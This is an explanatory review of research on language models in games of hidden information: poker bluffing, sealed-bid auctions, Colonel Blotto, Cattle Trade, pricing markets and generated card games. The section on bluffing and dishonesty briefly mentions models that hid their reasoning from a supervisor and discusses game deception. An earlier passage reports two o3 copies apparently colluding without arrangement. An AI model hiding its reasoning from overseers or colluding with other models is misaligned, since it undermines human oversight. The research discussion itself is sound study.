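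| GPT-4.1 | 1,000 | 60% | 19 ± 3 |
| o3 | 1,000 | 55% | 9 ± 3 |
| Expert human players | 100 | 48% | −4 ± 10 |
| Program trained to exploit Solly | 1,000 | 44% | −12 ± 3 |

Solly is a strong but imperfect player, since another program learned to beat it. The experts were veterans of the Wall Street games, and 100 hands are too few to show whether they or Solly play better.

Dewey and colleagues found that both language models calculated the odds of a bid from their own digits and generally assumed that nobody was bluffing. This makes their bids easy to interpret. If a player holds two 2s, the chance that the opponent has at least one more is 1 − (2/3)³, or about 70%, while the chance of at least two more is 26%. A player who bids only when the odds are better than even will therefore go up to "three 2s" and no further. The same calculation applies to any digit, so such a player never bids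 more than one above their own count, and a bid of "three 2s" means they hold at least two.

Cautious bidders also soon have to challenge, because their only alternative is to bid higher. The published shares of wins by bid and by challenge imply that GPT-4.1 made the final challenge in about 76% of hands and o3 in about 60%. Both models' challenges failed about 65% of the time. Not every failed challenge was a mistake, since a higher bid might have been worse. GPT-4.1 also never used the rebid, which lets a player escape a failed bluff.

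In a three-player test with Solly and two copies of o3, one copy won 15 units per 100 rounds, the other lost 12 and Solly lost 3. Dewey and colleagues suggest that the winning copy benefited from its seat. Each copy treated bids as honest evidence of the bidder's digits, and was right to do so for the other copy's bids. The researchers describe this as a subtle form of collusion, although the copies had no way to arrange it.

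Without help, newer models such as GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also lost to Solly. When Dewey and colleagues added Solly's probabilities for each action to the prompt, most models improved and some finished ahead of Solly. They take this as a sign that the models' reasoning adds something to Solly's strategy, because following that strategy alone should lead to a draw. But each of the newer models played only 200 rounds per version. The standard error is therefore about 7 units per 100 rounds, so a small lead could easily be luck.

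Across these games, the models' most consistent error is bluffing too little or too predictably, which makes their bets and bids reveal too much. Errors in hand choice have shrunk quickly in hold'em as models have improved, and rules supplied from outside the model reduce them further. The evidence on how models answer bluffs is more limited, consisting mainly of individual hands in which a model folded too readily and many failed challenges in Liar's Poker.

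### Is a bluff a kind of dishonesty?

*Poker Arena* treats bluffing as a form of deception and links its bluffing score to earlier research on models that deceived people outside games. In one of those experiments, models under pressure hid their reasoning from a supervisor. On this view, poker lets researchers observe the same abilities when money is at stake.

Kelly makes a related argument about Werewolf, a game in which some players must hide their identity and lie about it in conversation. A model has to play both sides, so researchers can test how well it deceives and detects deception without harming real people.

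The mathematics of bluffing supports the opposing argument, because a bluff made at the right rate doesn't give a competent opponent a false belief. In Kuhn poker, an opponent holding the Queen correctly expects one bet in four to come from a Jack. Wang and colleagues describe this kind of randomness as a way to control how much information a player gives away. Everyone at the table has also agreed that players may conceal their cards, and the model's instructions are to win chips.

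This argument is weaker against an opponent who doesn't expect bluffs. When Solly makes a false bid against a model that assumes everyone is honest, that model comes to believe something false. A person asking an assistant for advice is in a similar position, because they expect the truth. A bluff therefore shows that a model can misrepresent something when that helps it win, but not that it would do so where people rely on its honesty.

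A low rate of bluffing isn't a sign of honesty either. GPT-4.1 and o3 bid conservatively in Liar's Poker but overlooked that anyone might bluff, which shows a lack of skill. Written messages are closer to lies than bets are, but even DeepSeek V4 Pro's false claim about its uranium in Ricci's map game was a move against a rival in a game about threats.

A more direct test would be to ask the model about the hand afterwards, on its operator's behalf. If it bluffs its opponent but tells its operator the truth, it is distinguishing between the game and the world outside it. *Poker Arena* provides a little evidence of this kind. A separate model read the private reasoning behind Grok 4's six bluffs and judged that Grok had acknowledged its weak hand in all of them.

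## How do language models bid against hidden budgets and allocations?

A player must commit to a sealed bid before the opponent can see it, whereas a poker player can respond to each bet as it comes.

The earlier auction with the scout was a first-price auction, in which the winner pays their own bid. A bidder who offers what the prize is worth to them gains nothing by winning, so they should offer less. How much less depends on what the others are likely to bid.

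Suppose you have one rival. The prize is worth somewhere between 0 and 100 to each of you, with every value equally likely, and you know only your own. If the rival bids half of their value, their bid is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 50, so a bid of b wins with probability b/50. If the prize is worth v to you, your average profit is

(v − b) × b/50

For a prize worth 60, a bid of 40 earns 16 on average, a bid of 20 also earns 16, and a bid of 30 earns 18. Whatever the prize is worth, the best bid is half that amount. The same reasoning applies to your rival, so both of you bidding half your value is an equilibrium. With n bidders, the equilibrium bid is (n − 1)/n of the value, which is two thirds with three bidders and four fifths with five. Economists call bidding below your value shading. *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (2026) describes the same trade-off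 in a market where language model agents bid for steps of a job. A lower bid earns more per win but wins less often.

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Your bid affects whether you win, but not what you pay if you do. If you bid less than the prize is worth to you, you may miss a chance to buy it at a profit, and if you bid more, you may win at a loss. You therefore do best by bidding exactly what it is worth to you, and you don't need to guess the other bids.

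### Bids compared with theory and with people

In *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had five models bid in groups of three and compared their bids with people's bids in earlier experiments. They reconstructed the human bids from published summaries, so the human figures are approximate. The table shows the average distance between actual and theoretical bids, as a percentage of the average theoretical bid.

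| Bidder | First-price, private values | Second-price, private values | First-price, common value | Second-price, common value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 5.6 | 47.6 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | 0.2 | 30.2 | 14.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 3.0 | 59.5 | 30.9 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 8.7 | 60.0 | 40.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 9.7 | 54.1 | 27.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 38.2 | 54.9 | 53.7 | 32.3 |

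In a private-value auction, the prize is worth a different amount to each bidder, while in a common-value auction it is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. The two kinds of auction use different scales, so the first two columns of figures aren't comparable with the last two.

GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five models that reasons at length before answering, bid almost exactly as theory recommends when values were private. In first-price auctions, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash did not bid far enough below their values, as people also tend to do. The percentages for people and these three models are similar but not directly comparable, because the auctions had different numbers of bidders. The human figure comes from auctions with five bidders, where bidding one's full value exceeds the equilibrium bid by 25%, so on this reconstruction people hardly lowered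 their bids at all. The models faced only two rivals, and bidding full value would have exceeded the equilibrium bid by 50%, so GPT-4o made about half of the necessary reduction.

When people make errors in second-price auctions, they usually bid above their value, but GPT-4o bid below its value in 81% of its errors. *Engineering Simplicity* (Zhu, Shah and Parkes, 2026) found the same tendency to underbid in four older models. With values between 0 and 49, the average bid was too low by 0.5 for Claude 3.5 Haiku, 1.6 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, 3.3 for GPT-4o and 5.3 for Gemma 3 27B.

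These errors shrank when the price rose step by step and the models only had to say whether they would stay in. Gemma's average error fell from 5.3 to 0.3. The payment rule is the same, but each decision is simpler because a bidder should stay until the price reaches their value. Setting out the possible outcomes in the prompt roughly halved the errors, but the models' stated plans did not show a similar improvement in understanding. Zhu and colleagues chose models that still made mistakes, and report that more capable models already bid close to their value.

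### The winner's curse

Suppose several companies bid for an oil field that has a common value, meaning it is worth the same to all of them, but each has its own estimate of that value. The estimates may be right on average, but the highest is usually too high, and the company that made it usually wins. A company that ignores this when bidding will tend to pay more than the field is worth, which is called the winner's curse.

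In Shah and colleagues' auctions, each bidder's estimate of the prize's value could be up to 20 too high or too low. The highest of three such estimates is 10 too high on average, and the highest of seven is 15 too high. A careful bidder therefore works out what the prize would be worth if their own estimate were the highest and lowers their bid accordingly, making a larger correction when there are more rivals.

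In first-price auctions, GPT-4o did not lower its bids enough to avoid losses. The winner lost 2.54 on average with four bidders and 5.55 with seven, and the share of winners who made a profit fell from 24% to zero. In a classic experiment with people, winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven. GPT-4o did better in second-price auctions, where winners gained 1.30 on average with four bidders and lost 2.83 with seven.

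GPT-5-mini also made substantial errors in common-value auctions, although it was nearly perfect with private values. This is likely because the private-value answer is a textbook formula, while the common-value answer requires inferring what winning would imply about the item's value. Models had difficulty with a similar inference in poker, where they had to infer a card from a bet.

### Nine states and 100 trips

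In Colonel Blotto, which the mathematician Émile Borel described in 1921, a player chooses several hidden numbers, whereas a bidder in a single auction chooses one. In *Not Yet*, Dagaev, Ivanov and colleagues (2026) ran a version in which two presidential candidates each divide 100 campaign trips among nine states. The candidate who makes more trips to a state wins it, and they split it if they tie. The candidate who wins more states wins the match, regardless of the margin.

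Any fixed allocation loses to an opponent who knows it. The opponent gives up the state with the most trips. The other eight states have at most 88 trips in total, so the opponent can put one more trip in each, using at most 96, and win eight states to one. In equilibrium, players must therefore choose their allocations at random.

In the tournament, by contrast, each entrant submitted one allocation, which played a single match against every other entry. Entrants couldn't respond to a particular opponent, so they had to predict what the other entrants would do as a group. There are about 350 billion ways to divide all 100 trips.

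The obvious entry is an even split, with 11 trips to each of eight states and 12 to the ninth. An entrant who expects many even splits can give up one state and put slightly more into the remaining eight. Someone who expects that can give up two, and so on. Giving up more states stops being useful when five are left with about 20 trips each, because a candidate needs five states to win.

The winner of the first tournament, which had only human entries, made 4, 13, 3, 17, 21, 3, 21, 5 and 13 trips to the nine states. This allocation beats an even split by five states to four. It wins six states against an opponent who makes 20 trips to each of the first, third, fifth, seventh and ninth states and none to the others. The small numbers matter here, because two of those six states are won with only 3 and 5 trips. The two 21s narrowly beat any opponent who chose the round number 20 for those states.

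Models joined the second tournament, and the third had as many model entries as human ones. People took all the top ten places in both tournaments. The table shows the third tournament, in which each entry played 413 matches. The average scores are calculated from the published results for each model.

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Entries | 207 | 207 |
| Average score | 238 | 175 |
| States won per match | 4.63 | 4.37 |
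| Entries with no state above 11 trips | 2% | 28% |
| Entries with one state above 11 trips | 7% | 27% |
| Entries with five states above 11 trips | 48% | 19% |

Dagaev and colleagues attribute the difference to the models' reliance on stereotyped numbers. About 85% of the numbers in the models' entries ended in 0, 1 or 2. Some 43% ended in 1, compared with 18.5% in people's entries, probably because an even split among nine states gives each about 11 trips. Entries that gave no state more than 11 trips were predictable and also left at least one trip unused.

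Most people hardly changed their entries between tournaments, although they knew that the opponents were different. They won with their usual approach, not by adapting to the models. That approach, with five strong states and a few trips in each of the others, worked well against all three groups. In the third tournament, human entries with five strong states scored about 44 points more than those with one, after adjustment for age, education and other differences.

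Entries with eight strong states won more states per match, about 5.6, but did not clearly win more matches. They could beat an even split by eight states to one, but that counts the same as winning by five to four. They would also tend to lose narrowly to entries with five strong states.

People beat the models as a group, but the models' scores also varied widely. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 294 points, Grok 4 291, GPT-5 277 and o3 268, all well above the human average of 238, while Llama 3.1 8B averaged 67. People also had an advantage in the race for the top ten because they submitted 207 entries, while each of the four best models supplied only eight to ten.

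The prompt may have held back some models. It asked for the nine numbers first and the explanation last, so a model that doesn't reason before it replies had to choose its numbers before writing any argument for them. The four best models all reason first, but reasoning first wasn't enough on its own, since Kimi K2 Thinking also does this and averaged 210. The human entrants may have been better at the game than most people. They were volunteers who came mainly through the researchers' YouTube and social media channels, and more than half worked or studied in science, mathematics or technology.

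### Spending one budget over many auctions

A bidder with a limited budget also has to decide what to save for later. In *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) tested this with GPT-4-era models. Three bidders, each with $20,000 or $40,000, competed for ten items in open auctions. Every bidder received an estimate 10% above each item's true value, so a bidder who paid the estimated $2,200 for an item worth $2,000 lost $200.

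This setting can show whether a bidder leaves a margin for error, but it doesn't fully reproduce the winner's curse because everyone's estimate is too high. In the winner's curse, estimates mislead the winner even though they are right on average.

GPT-4 did best among the models, but a simple program that raised by the minimum amount, up to a fixed limit on each item, beat most of them in most settings. GPT-3.5 Turbo often withdrew with money left. People did worse than GPT-4 Turbo when the items came in random order and better when they could anticipate the order.

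### The rules of Cattle Trade

In those auctions the bids were public. In *Cattle Trade*, players also make hidden offers from hidden money. Müller and Müller (2026), in *CATTLE TRADE*, adapted it from a 1985 card game known in English as *You're Bluffing!* Four players collect animals over 50 to 60 turns. There are ten kinds of animal with four cards each, and only complete sets of four count. A set is worth between 10 points for chickens and 1,000 for horses. The final score is

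(total value of complete sets) × (number of complete sets)

Three sets worth 1,250 in total therefore score 3,750, more than the two most valuable sets, which score 3,600. A player who already has those three sets and completes a set of cats, worth only 90, raises their score from 3,750 to 5,360, so paying far more than 90 for the last cat can make sense.

Each player starts with four money cards worth 10 coins, one worth 50 and two worth nothing, for a total of 90 coins. Opponents can see how many money cards a player has but not their values. Nobody gives change, so a player who owes 60 and has only a 100 card must pay 100. Each time a donkey comes up for auction, every player receives the same payment, which grows from 50 for the first donkey to 500 for the fourth.

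On each turn, a player can auction the next animal card or challenge an opponent for an animal they both own.

In an auction, the other three players bid. The auctioneer can sell the card to the highest bidder or keep it by paying that bidder the amount they bid. A high bid may therefore give the auctioneer a lot of money, while a low one lets the auctioneer keep the card cheaply. A winning bidder who can't pay must reveal all their money, and the auction starts again. If the same player bids more than they have a second time, they are out of that auction.

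In a challenge, the player puts some money cards face down. The opponent sees how many there are and has two choices:

1. Accept, which means taking the money unseen and handing over the animal.
2. Counter with their own face-down offer. The players then swap the money, and whoever offered more gets the animal. If they tie, they make new offers, and after three ties the challenger wins.

If both players own at least two of the animal, two cards change hands instead of one.

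The zero-value cards make bluffing possible, because three cards in an offer could be worth 150 coins or nothing. An offer of zeros wins the animal for free if the opponent accepts, but any positive counter beats it. Against an opponent with no money, such an offer always wins, because they can only accept it or counter with zeros, and three ties give the challenger the animal.

This makes it valuable to know how much money an opponent has left, and a careful player can often work it out. Everyone starts with the same amount, and auction prices and donkey payments are public, so only the sums exchanged in challenges are secret. If an opponent buys the first animal for 60, they have 30 left, and a bid of 40 will beat them in the next auction.

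### Seven models and three programs

Müller and Müller ran 242 games with seven inexpensive models and three fixed programs. One program, TrackerAgent, counts cards, estimates each rival's money and bids just above what the rival can afford. Another, SetRaceAgent, spends aggressively to complete sets. The third, EconomyAgent, limits its spending and avoids enriching the leader. The table covers 98 games, 70 played only between models and 28 in which one model faced all three programs.

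| Player | Skill rating | Points per coin spent | Auctions with a bid above its money | Bids that raised its own leading bid | Challenges with only zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 30.1 | 1.77 | 0% | 22% | 9% |
| *TrackerAgent* | 28.7 | 1.55 | 0% | 59% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 28.0 | 1.46 | 0.35% | 7% | 7% |
| *SetRaceAgent* | 27.3 | 1.46 | 0% | 67% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.4 | 0.80 | 0.43% | 5% | 16% |
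| DeepSeek V3.2 | 23.9 | 0.70 | 0.49% | 75% | 17% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 22.6 | 0.74 | 0.47% | 75% | 15% |
| *EconomyAgent* | 22.1 | 0.78 | 0% | 60% | 31% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 21.8 | 0.69 | 0.87% | 9% | 16% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 20.5 | 0.23 | 1.20% | 79% | 26% |

TrackerAgent outranked six of the seven models, although its lead over Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite is too small to be meaningful. In a larger group of games, one model faced various combinations of the programs. A player of average strength would win 25% of these games. Gemini 3 Flash won 68% and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite won 50%. DeepSeek, GPT-5.4 Nano and Claude Haiku won between 7% and 14%, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite won none of its 28 games.

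The weaker models were more likely to bid more money than they had, and the programs never did. But even Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite did this in only about one auction in 80, too rarely to explain its results. Its ordinary bids did more harm, because they averaged two and a half times the value of the animal's complete set, and it seldom completed the sets that might have justified such prices. It also bid as aggressively early in the game as late, while the stronger players saved their money for the end.

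The models sometimes raised their own leading bids. In one auction, DeepSeek raised its bid from 10 coins to 850 over 49 rounds while nobody else was bidding. Müller and Müller list this among the failures of weak models, but their table gives little support for that. All three programs raised their own bids more than half the time, while Claude Haiku rarely did and still finished near the bottom. The auction ended only when everyone passed in the same round, so the leader had to choose again each time. Bidders were also told in the prompt that they must go above the current price to win, but not that the leader could pass.

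A clearer mistake was to challenge an opponent after running out of money. In one game, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite spent all its money and then challenged an opponent for a goose. It could offer only zeros, and the opponent won with a counteroffer of 10 coins.

Gemini 3 Flash also offered zero coins, but to opponents who had run out of money. When it challenged a rich opponent for a valuable animal, it offered 500 coins or more. It stood out for its choice of opponent, since it bluffed less often than most players. In one game, it paid far more than face value to complete a fourth set, and the multiplier gained it about 1,800 points. Its bids averaged about a quarter of the set's value early in the game and two and a half times that value at the end.

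Long reasoning wasn't essential. Gemini 3 Flash wrote about 1,500 tokens per decision, while Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote about 80 and still came third.

### Was it a fair contest?

All seven models were cheap and ran at a low reasoning setting, with a limit of 4,096 tokens per response, so the results don't show how the strongest models of the time would have played. Luck also had a large effect. Gemini 3 Flash's median score was 5,250, with a standard deviation of 4,026, and Claude Sonnet played only 14 games.

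The programs received exact data and did exact arithmetic, while the models had to read a text description. Müller and Müller acknowledge that the models may have made some mistakes by misreading numbers or losing track of the game. They also write that no model matched TrackerAgent's card counting despite receiving the same observable information. This comparison is too generous to TrackerAgent, which stored every event, while each prompt showed a model only about the last ten events and its own notes of up to 300 tokens. A model that hadn't written down an early purchase could no longer use it to estimate a rival's money.

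A fairer test would give the models the full record, or a calculator that updates each rival's possible balance. Comparing their results with TrackerAgent's would then show whether their main weakness is keeping track of the information or using it.

### A currency that buys the future

*SidConArena* (Feng, Chen and He, 2026) tested larger models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, in a trading game based on the board game *Sidereal Confluence*. Players negotiate trades, use resources to produce others, and then make sealed bids for permanent assets. The highest bidder chooses first, and each buyer pays their full bid in a resource called Ships.

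The rules gave each Ship a value of about 1, but the models often treated Ships as worth more. GPT-4o-mini traded resources worth 3 for one Ship and considered it a good deal. Qwen-Plus proposed trading one Ship for resources worth 5.5. Feng and colleagues suggest that the models treat Ships as scarce and important because of their role in bidding, and neglect the listed value.

These examples don't prove that the players overpaid. A player who needs one more Ship to win a productive asset should pay more than 1 for it, just as the last cat can be worth far more than 90. To show that a price was too high, an evaluator would have to estimate what the extra Ship could win in the next auction. The study reports only a handful of such trades, and its tournament between different models had 20 games.

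Other examples point to weak planning. One model held a scarce resource that two others wanted and accepted the first offer without asking the other buyer for a better one. Another made sensible choices each turn but bought too few productive assets early, so it had little to convert into points at the end. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash earned the most when all the players in a game used the same model.

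### Stronger models as sellers

The most thorough test of stronger models reverses the auction, so that sellers compete for buyers. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?*, Ahmed, Cai and colleagues (2026) put 11 models from four companies in a simulated market called Bazaar. In each round, a model makes a separate sealed offer to each of 24 customers, choosing one of 125 product designs and a price. Each customer takes the best of four offers, one from the model and three from simple programs that raise their prices after making a sale and lower them after losing one.

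The model doesn't know what the customers want or what its rivals' costs and next offers are. Afterwards, it sees only the winning design and price. It faces the same trade-off as a first-price bidder, because a lower price wins more customers but earns less from each. The table shows some results over about 79 rounds, averaged across ten runs (three for GPT-5.5 at extra high reasoning).

| Seller | Reasoning | Profit | Customers won | Profit per win |
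|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | extra high | $2,976 | 68% | $2.39 |
| GPT-5.5 | extra high | $2,693 | 77% | $1.91 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | high | $2,614 | 78% | $1.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | high | $1,936 | 76% | $1.38 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | extra high | $1,492 | 65% | $1.26 |
| *Thompson sampling* | – | $1,426 | 66% | $1.17 |
| GPT-5.5 | medium | $941 | 62% | $0.83 |
| GPT-5.4 | none | $266 | 36% | $0.40 |

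Claude Opus 4.6 earned the most because it charged more, although Gemini 3.1 Pro won more customers. GPT-5.4 earned seven times as much with high reasoning as with none. With high reasoning, it lost fewer customers it could have served profitably but gave up more money by charging too little, partly because it made more sales.

The most profitable seller earned less than a third of the highest possible profit, which is unreachable because it requires knowing every customer's preferences and every rival's offer in advance. A more realistic comparison is Thompson sampling, a simple statistical method that chooses offers at random, favouring those that its results so far suggest are best. Nine of the 21 combinations of model and reasoning setting earned less than Thompson sampling, even though it learned only whether each offer had won, while the models also saw the winning design and price.

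An operator might therefore prefer to let a program set the price. But *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?* (2026), which compares the bids of six small reasoning models with exact calculations, points out that a real bidding agent must also weigh things a calculator can't, such as an advertiser's notes or a brand's goals.

Bazaar also tests whether a model notices that a hidden fact has changed. Between rounds 31 and 40, half the customers switched their preferences without warning. GPT-5.3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had learned fastest before the change, raising their win rates by 46 and 40 percentage points. They were among the slowest to adapt afterward, and on average their win rates ended 19 points below their earlier peak. Gemini 3.1 Pro recovered fastest.

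## Does skill in these games carry over to games a model has never seen?

Textbooks and program libraries have repeated the solution to Kuhn poker for decades, so a language model's training data probably includes how often to bluff with the Jack. A model that bluffs at the right rate may be reproducing that answer rather than working it out. GPT-5-mini's near-perfect bids in private-value auctions may have the same explanation.

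### Famous games in disguise

One way to test whether a model is relying on memory of a game is to change how the game looks but not how it works. Rada and Lisý (2026), in *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory*, did this with tic-tac-toe. In one version, players take turns claiming numbers from 1 to 9, and the first to hold three that add up to 15 wins. This is the same game because the nine numbers can be arranged in a three-by-three square where every row, column and diagonal adds up to 15. Since this version is itself a well-known puzzle, they also tried adding 5 to every number, which raises the winning total to 30.

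Six small and medium-sized models played each version 100 times against a perfect opponent. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite chose an optimal move 95.6% of the time in the ordinary game and 99.1% in the disguised version with larger numbers, although it named tic-tac-toe in only a quarter of its reasoning summaries for the disguised version. Two of the weaker models played worse in the disguised version, with GPT-5 nano falling from 88.0% to 78.5% and GPT-OSS from 90.1% to 77.9%. The other three did as well or slightly better, so most of these models didn't need the familiar board.

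Some solutions are also too large to memorise. Mathematicians have known for decades that the first player can force a win in Connect Four. Yet GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.2 each lost all ten games to a moderately strong search program.

Players have full information in both games, and a disguised game still has a published solution. A stricter test needs games created after the models were trained.

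### A program that invents betting games

Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026), in *GENSTRAT*, built a generator for such games, all of them zero-sum card games for two players. The generator first draws a sequence of phases, which can include betting, auctions, simultaneous choices and chances to look at hidden cards. It then sets the deck, the hand sizes, the scoring and conditions such as "if either player holds a pair", and assembles a rulebook from the text for each part.

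Random combinations often make bad games, so the generator simulates 2,000 deals of each game with random moves and rejects the game if, for example, one seat wins more than 65% of the decided deals. It kept 2,000 of 12,351 games, and the researchers picked 50 that differed as much as possible. They want to measure how well a model applies its general knowledge of betting to games whose solutions it can't have memorised.

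Many of these games include some form of scouting. In 12 of the 50, for instance, the prize in an auction can be a peek at a random card.

### A peek that is worth nothing

Game 4643 shows how complicated the rules can become. The deck has eight cards: the 10, Jack, Queen and King of clubs and hearts. A hand's score is the sum of its card values, which run from 10 for a 10 to 13 for a King, but each King then subtracts 3 points and a pair of Jacks adds 3. A King is therefore worth no more than a 10, so a player relying on poker habits could overvalue it.

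1. The players, Alice and Bob, each start with 10 chips, put 3 in the pot and receive three cards.
2. Certain hands give their holder a secret position and a free look at one of the opponent's cards. Alice gets one if her cards are all of one suit, which happens in one deal in seven. Bob gets one if his cards are all of one suit or include at least two clubs, which happens in four deals in seven.
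3. They bet any amount they can afford. If this leaves either player with 3 chips or fewer, the betting ends and they skip to step 7.
4. Each player may peek at a random card in the opponent's hand. There is a 50% chance that the peek costs a chip, which goes into the pot.
5. Each player draws one of the two cards left in the deck.
6. The player with more chips secretly gets another free peek (a coin flip decides if they are level). A second round of betting follows, with bets of one chip.
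7. If either player has a pair, both secretly choose Press, Hold or Bluff, and the combination can move one or two chips between them. If Alice has a King, each player may then swap a random card with the other.
8. The higher hand takes the pot.

The peek in step 4 costs a chip but gives a player no useful information. After step 5 the two players hold all eight cards between them, so each can work out the other's entire hand, and neither player bets between the peek and the draw. Suppose Alice has the Queen and Jack of clubs and the 10 of hearts, peeks and sees the Queen of hearts, then draws the Jack of hearts. Bob must have the Queen of hearts, the 10 of clubs and both Kings, and she would have known this without peeking. The free peek in step 6 is worthless for the same reason.

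Counting how often models peek in this game would be a simple test of whether they recognise useless scouting. Shadarevian and colleagues don't report how often models peeked in this or any other game, or what they gained from it. Their results measure how well models play games that include scouting, without measuring scouting skill separately.

The rulebooks for 12 games also misstated when a player pays for a secret action. They said the payment came at the end of the game, but the program took the chip immediately, where the opponent could see it. The researchers later corrected the sentence and gave models the same decisions again. The models' choices didn't change, except for bids in one auction where the wording had a separate known problem.

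### Five measures of difficulty

Shadarevian and colleagues describe each game with five measures, which they calculate by having simple programs play it thousands of times:

- **State space** is the number of different situations that players reach in 3,000 random deals, on a logarithmic scale.
- **Temporal contingency** is how much the comparison between moves depends on what happens in the rest of the deal.
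- **Opponent dependence** is how much that comparison depends on who the opponent is.
- **Information** is how much a player loses by planning as if they hadn't seen their own cards.
- **Precision** is the cost of a small departure from the best move, such as betting one chip too many.

Temporal contingency matters most for the results. Let Q(a, c) be the expected result of move a in context c, where the context includes the unseen cards, the opponent's strategy and the player's own later moves. The variation in Q has three parts. Some moves are better on average (V_a), some contexts are luckier whatever the player does (V_c), and some moves are better only in certain contexts (V_ac). The measure is the last part's share of the total, averaged over decisions:

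V_ac / (V_a + V_c + V_ac)

Suppose two contexts are equally likely. Betting wins 3 chips in one and loses 1 in the other, while checking wins 1 in both. Then V_a is 0, V_c is 1 and V_ac is 1, so the measure is one half. If betting were always two chips better than checking, the measure would be zero.

The measure's name suggests planning ahead, but a game can also score high because of hidden cards. In an example from Shadarevian and colleagues, a player makes one guess about a hidden coin, and the game scores the maximum of 1 although there is nothing to plan.

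### Twelve models and 50 games

Nine models played in April and May 2026, and three newer ones joined in September. Each pair of models that met played every deal twice with the seats swapped, for a total of 40,412 matches. Each match is a single deal, and the models have no memory of earlier matches. The ratings average zero and measure the difference between the two players' results in chips per game, so winning 3 chips from an opponent counts as 6.

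| Model | Rating, all 50 games | 95% interval | Rating, eight hardest games | Rating, ten fresh games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | +0.72 | +0.52 to +0.94 | +1.52 | +0.82 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.64 | +0.55 to +0.73 | +1.22 | +0.73 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +0.63 | +0.42 to +0.84 | +0.74 | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.63 | +0.56 to +0.70 | +1.28 | +0.65 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +0.45 | +0.34 to +0.56 | +0.72 | +0.52 |
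| Claude Fable 5.1 | +0.45 | +0.24 to +0.64 | +1.10 | +0.69 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.16 | +0.08 to +0.25 | +0.11 | – |
| Gemma 4 31B | +0.05 | −0.03 to +0.13 | −0.26 | −0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | −0.14 | −0.22 to −0.06 | −0.10 | −0.33 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | −0.47 | −0.56 to −0.39 | −1.07 | −0.52 |
| Qwen 3.5 | −0.55 | −0.64 to −0.47 | −1.22 | −0.61 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.56 | −2.67 to −2.45 | −4.05 | −1.76 |

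The top four are too close to rank. GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash also played only three to five opponents each, so their ratings are the least certain.

The gap between the best and worst models grows from 3.3 chips over all 50 games to 5.6 on the eight hardest. Higher stakes explain part of this growth, and after adjusting for them, the gap is 1.35 times as large instead of 1.7. The researchers also fitted their combined difficulty measure partly to the models' results, which could exaggerate the gap. But the gap is nearly the same, 5.2 chips, on the eight games with the most temporal contingency, which they could identify without any results.

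More than half of the three weakest models' deficit against the top six comes from deals in which they hold weak cards, and their most damaging mistake in those deals is calling a bet. Llama's rating also partly reflects how well it reads. The rulebooks run from about 8,600 to 39,000 characters, and controlling for their length removes much of Llama's extra loss in games with many states.

### Nearly perfect moves, hardly any randomness

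Shadarevian and colleagues solved 27 of the 50 games and had ten of the models play against the equilibrium strategy. The five frontier models broke even, averaging −0.004 chips per deal (between −0.24 and +0.28). The three weakest models lost 0.88 chips per deal.

Regret, which measures how much worse a move is than the best one available, was also calculated for 66,306 tournament decisions in 24 of the 50 games. GPT-6 Astra's move was as good as the best available 99.1% of the time. Most of the other frontier models dropped to between 87% and 95% on the hardest third of the 24 games. These figures describe the easier part of the set, because many of the 50 games are too large to solve, including most of those that best distinguish stronger models from weaker ones.

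As in poker, neither result can show whether a model mixes its moves at the right rates. To check this, the researchers found situations where equilibrium play is random and gave each model the same prompt ten times. GPT-6 Astra gave more than one answer in only 9% of them. Even so, an opponent who knew exactly how it played in these situations could gain only about 0.02 chips per deal. The figure was 0.06 on average for the top models and 0.13 for the weakest. These small gains assume that the model plays the rest of the game perfectly, and they come from games small enough to solve.

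GPT-6 Astra's good play didn't always win chips from weak opponents. In one three-card game, a public announcement reveals who holds the Queen. The equilibrium strategy is to bet every King and 9 out of 13 Jacks, which makes 9 in 22 bets bluffs. GPT-6 Astra worked this out and bluffed against Llama, which called every time and won six chips from each bluff. GPT-6 Astra's rating in this game was −0.95. GPT-5.4 worked out the same equilibrium but always folded the Queen. Folding happened to be right, because almost every bet in the tournament came from a King.

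### What it is worth to know the opponent

In another experiment, Shadarevian and colleagues had three models write complete strategies for 20 of the games, and programs then played those strategies. Other models played against these programs on the same deals, with and without a description of the program's strategy. The description raised their results by an average of 0.72 chips per game (interval 0.19 to 1.30).

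For five solved games, each model's play could be scored from 0 (the worst possible response to the program) to 1 (the best). GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01 (values above 1 are due to chance). Llama scored 0.53 either way. As in hide-and-seek, the harder part for strong models is finding out how the opponent plays.

All four model families tested did better with a higher reasoning setting, by 0.06 to 0.53 chips per game. Only the largest gain, for Gemini 3.1 Pro, was clearly more than luck, and it came from just three games.

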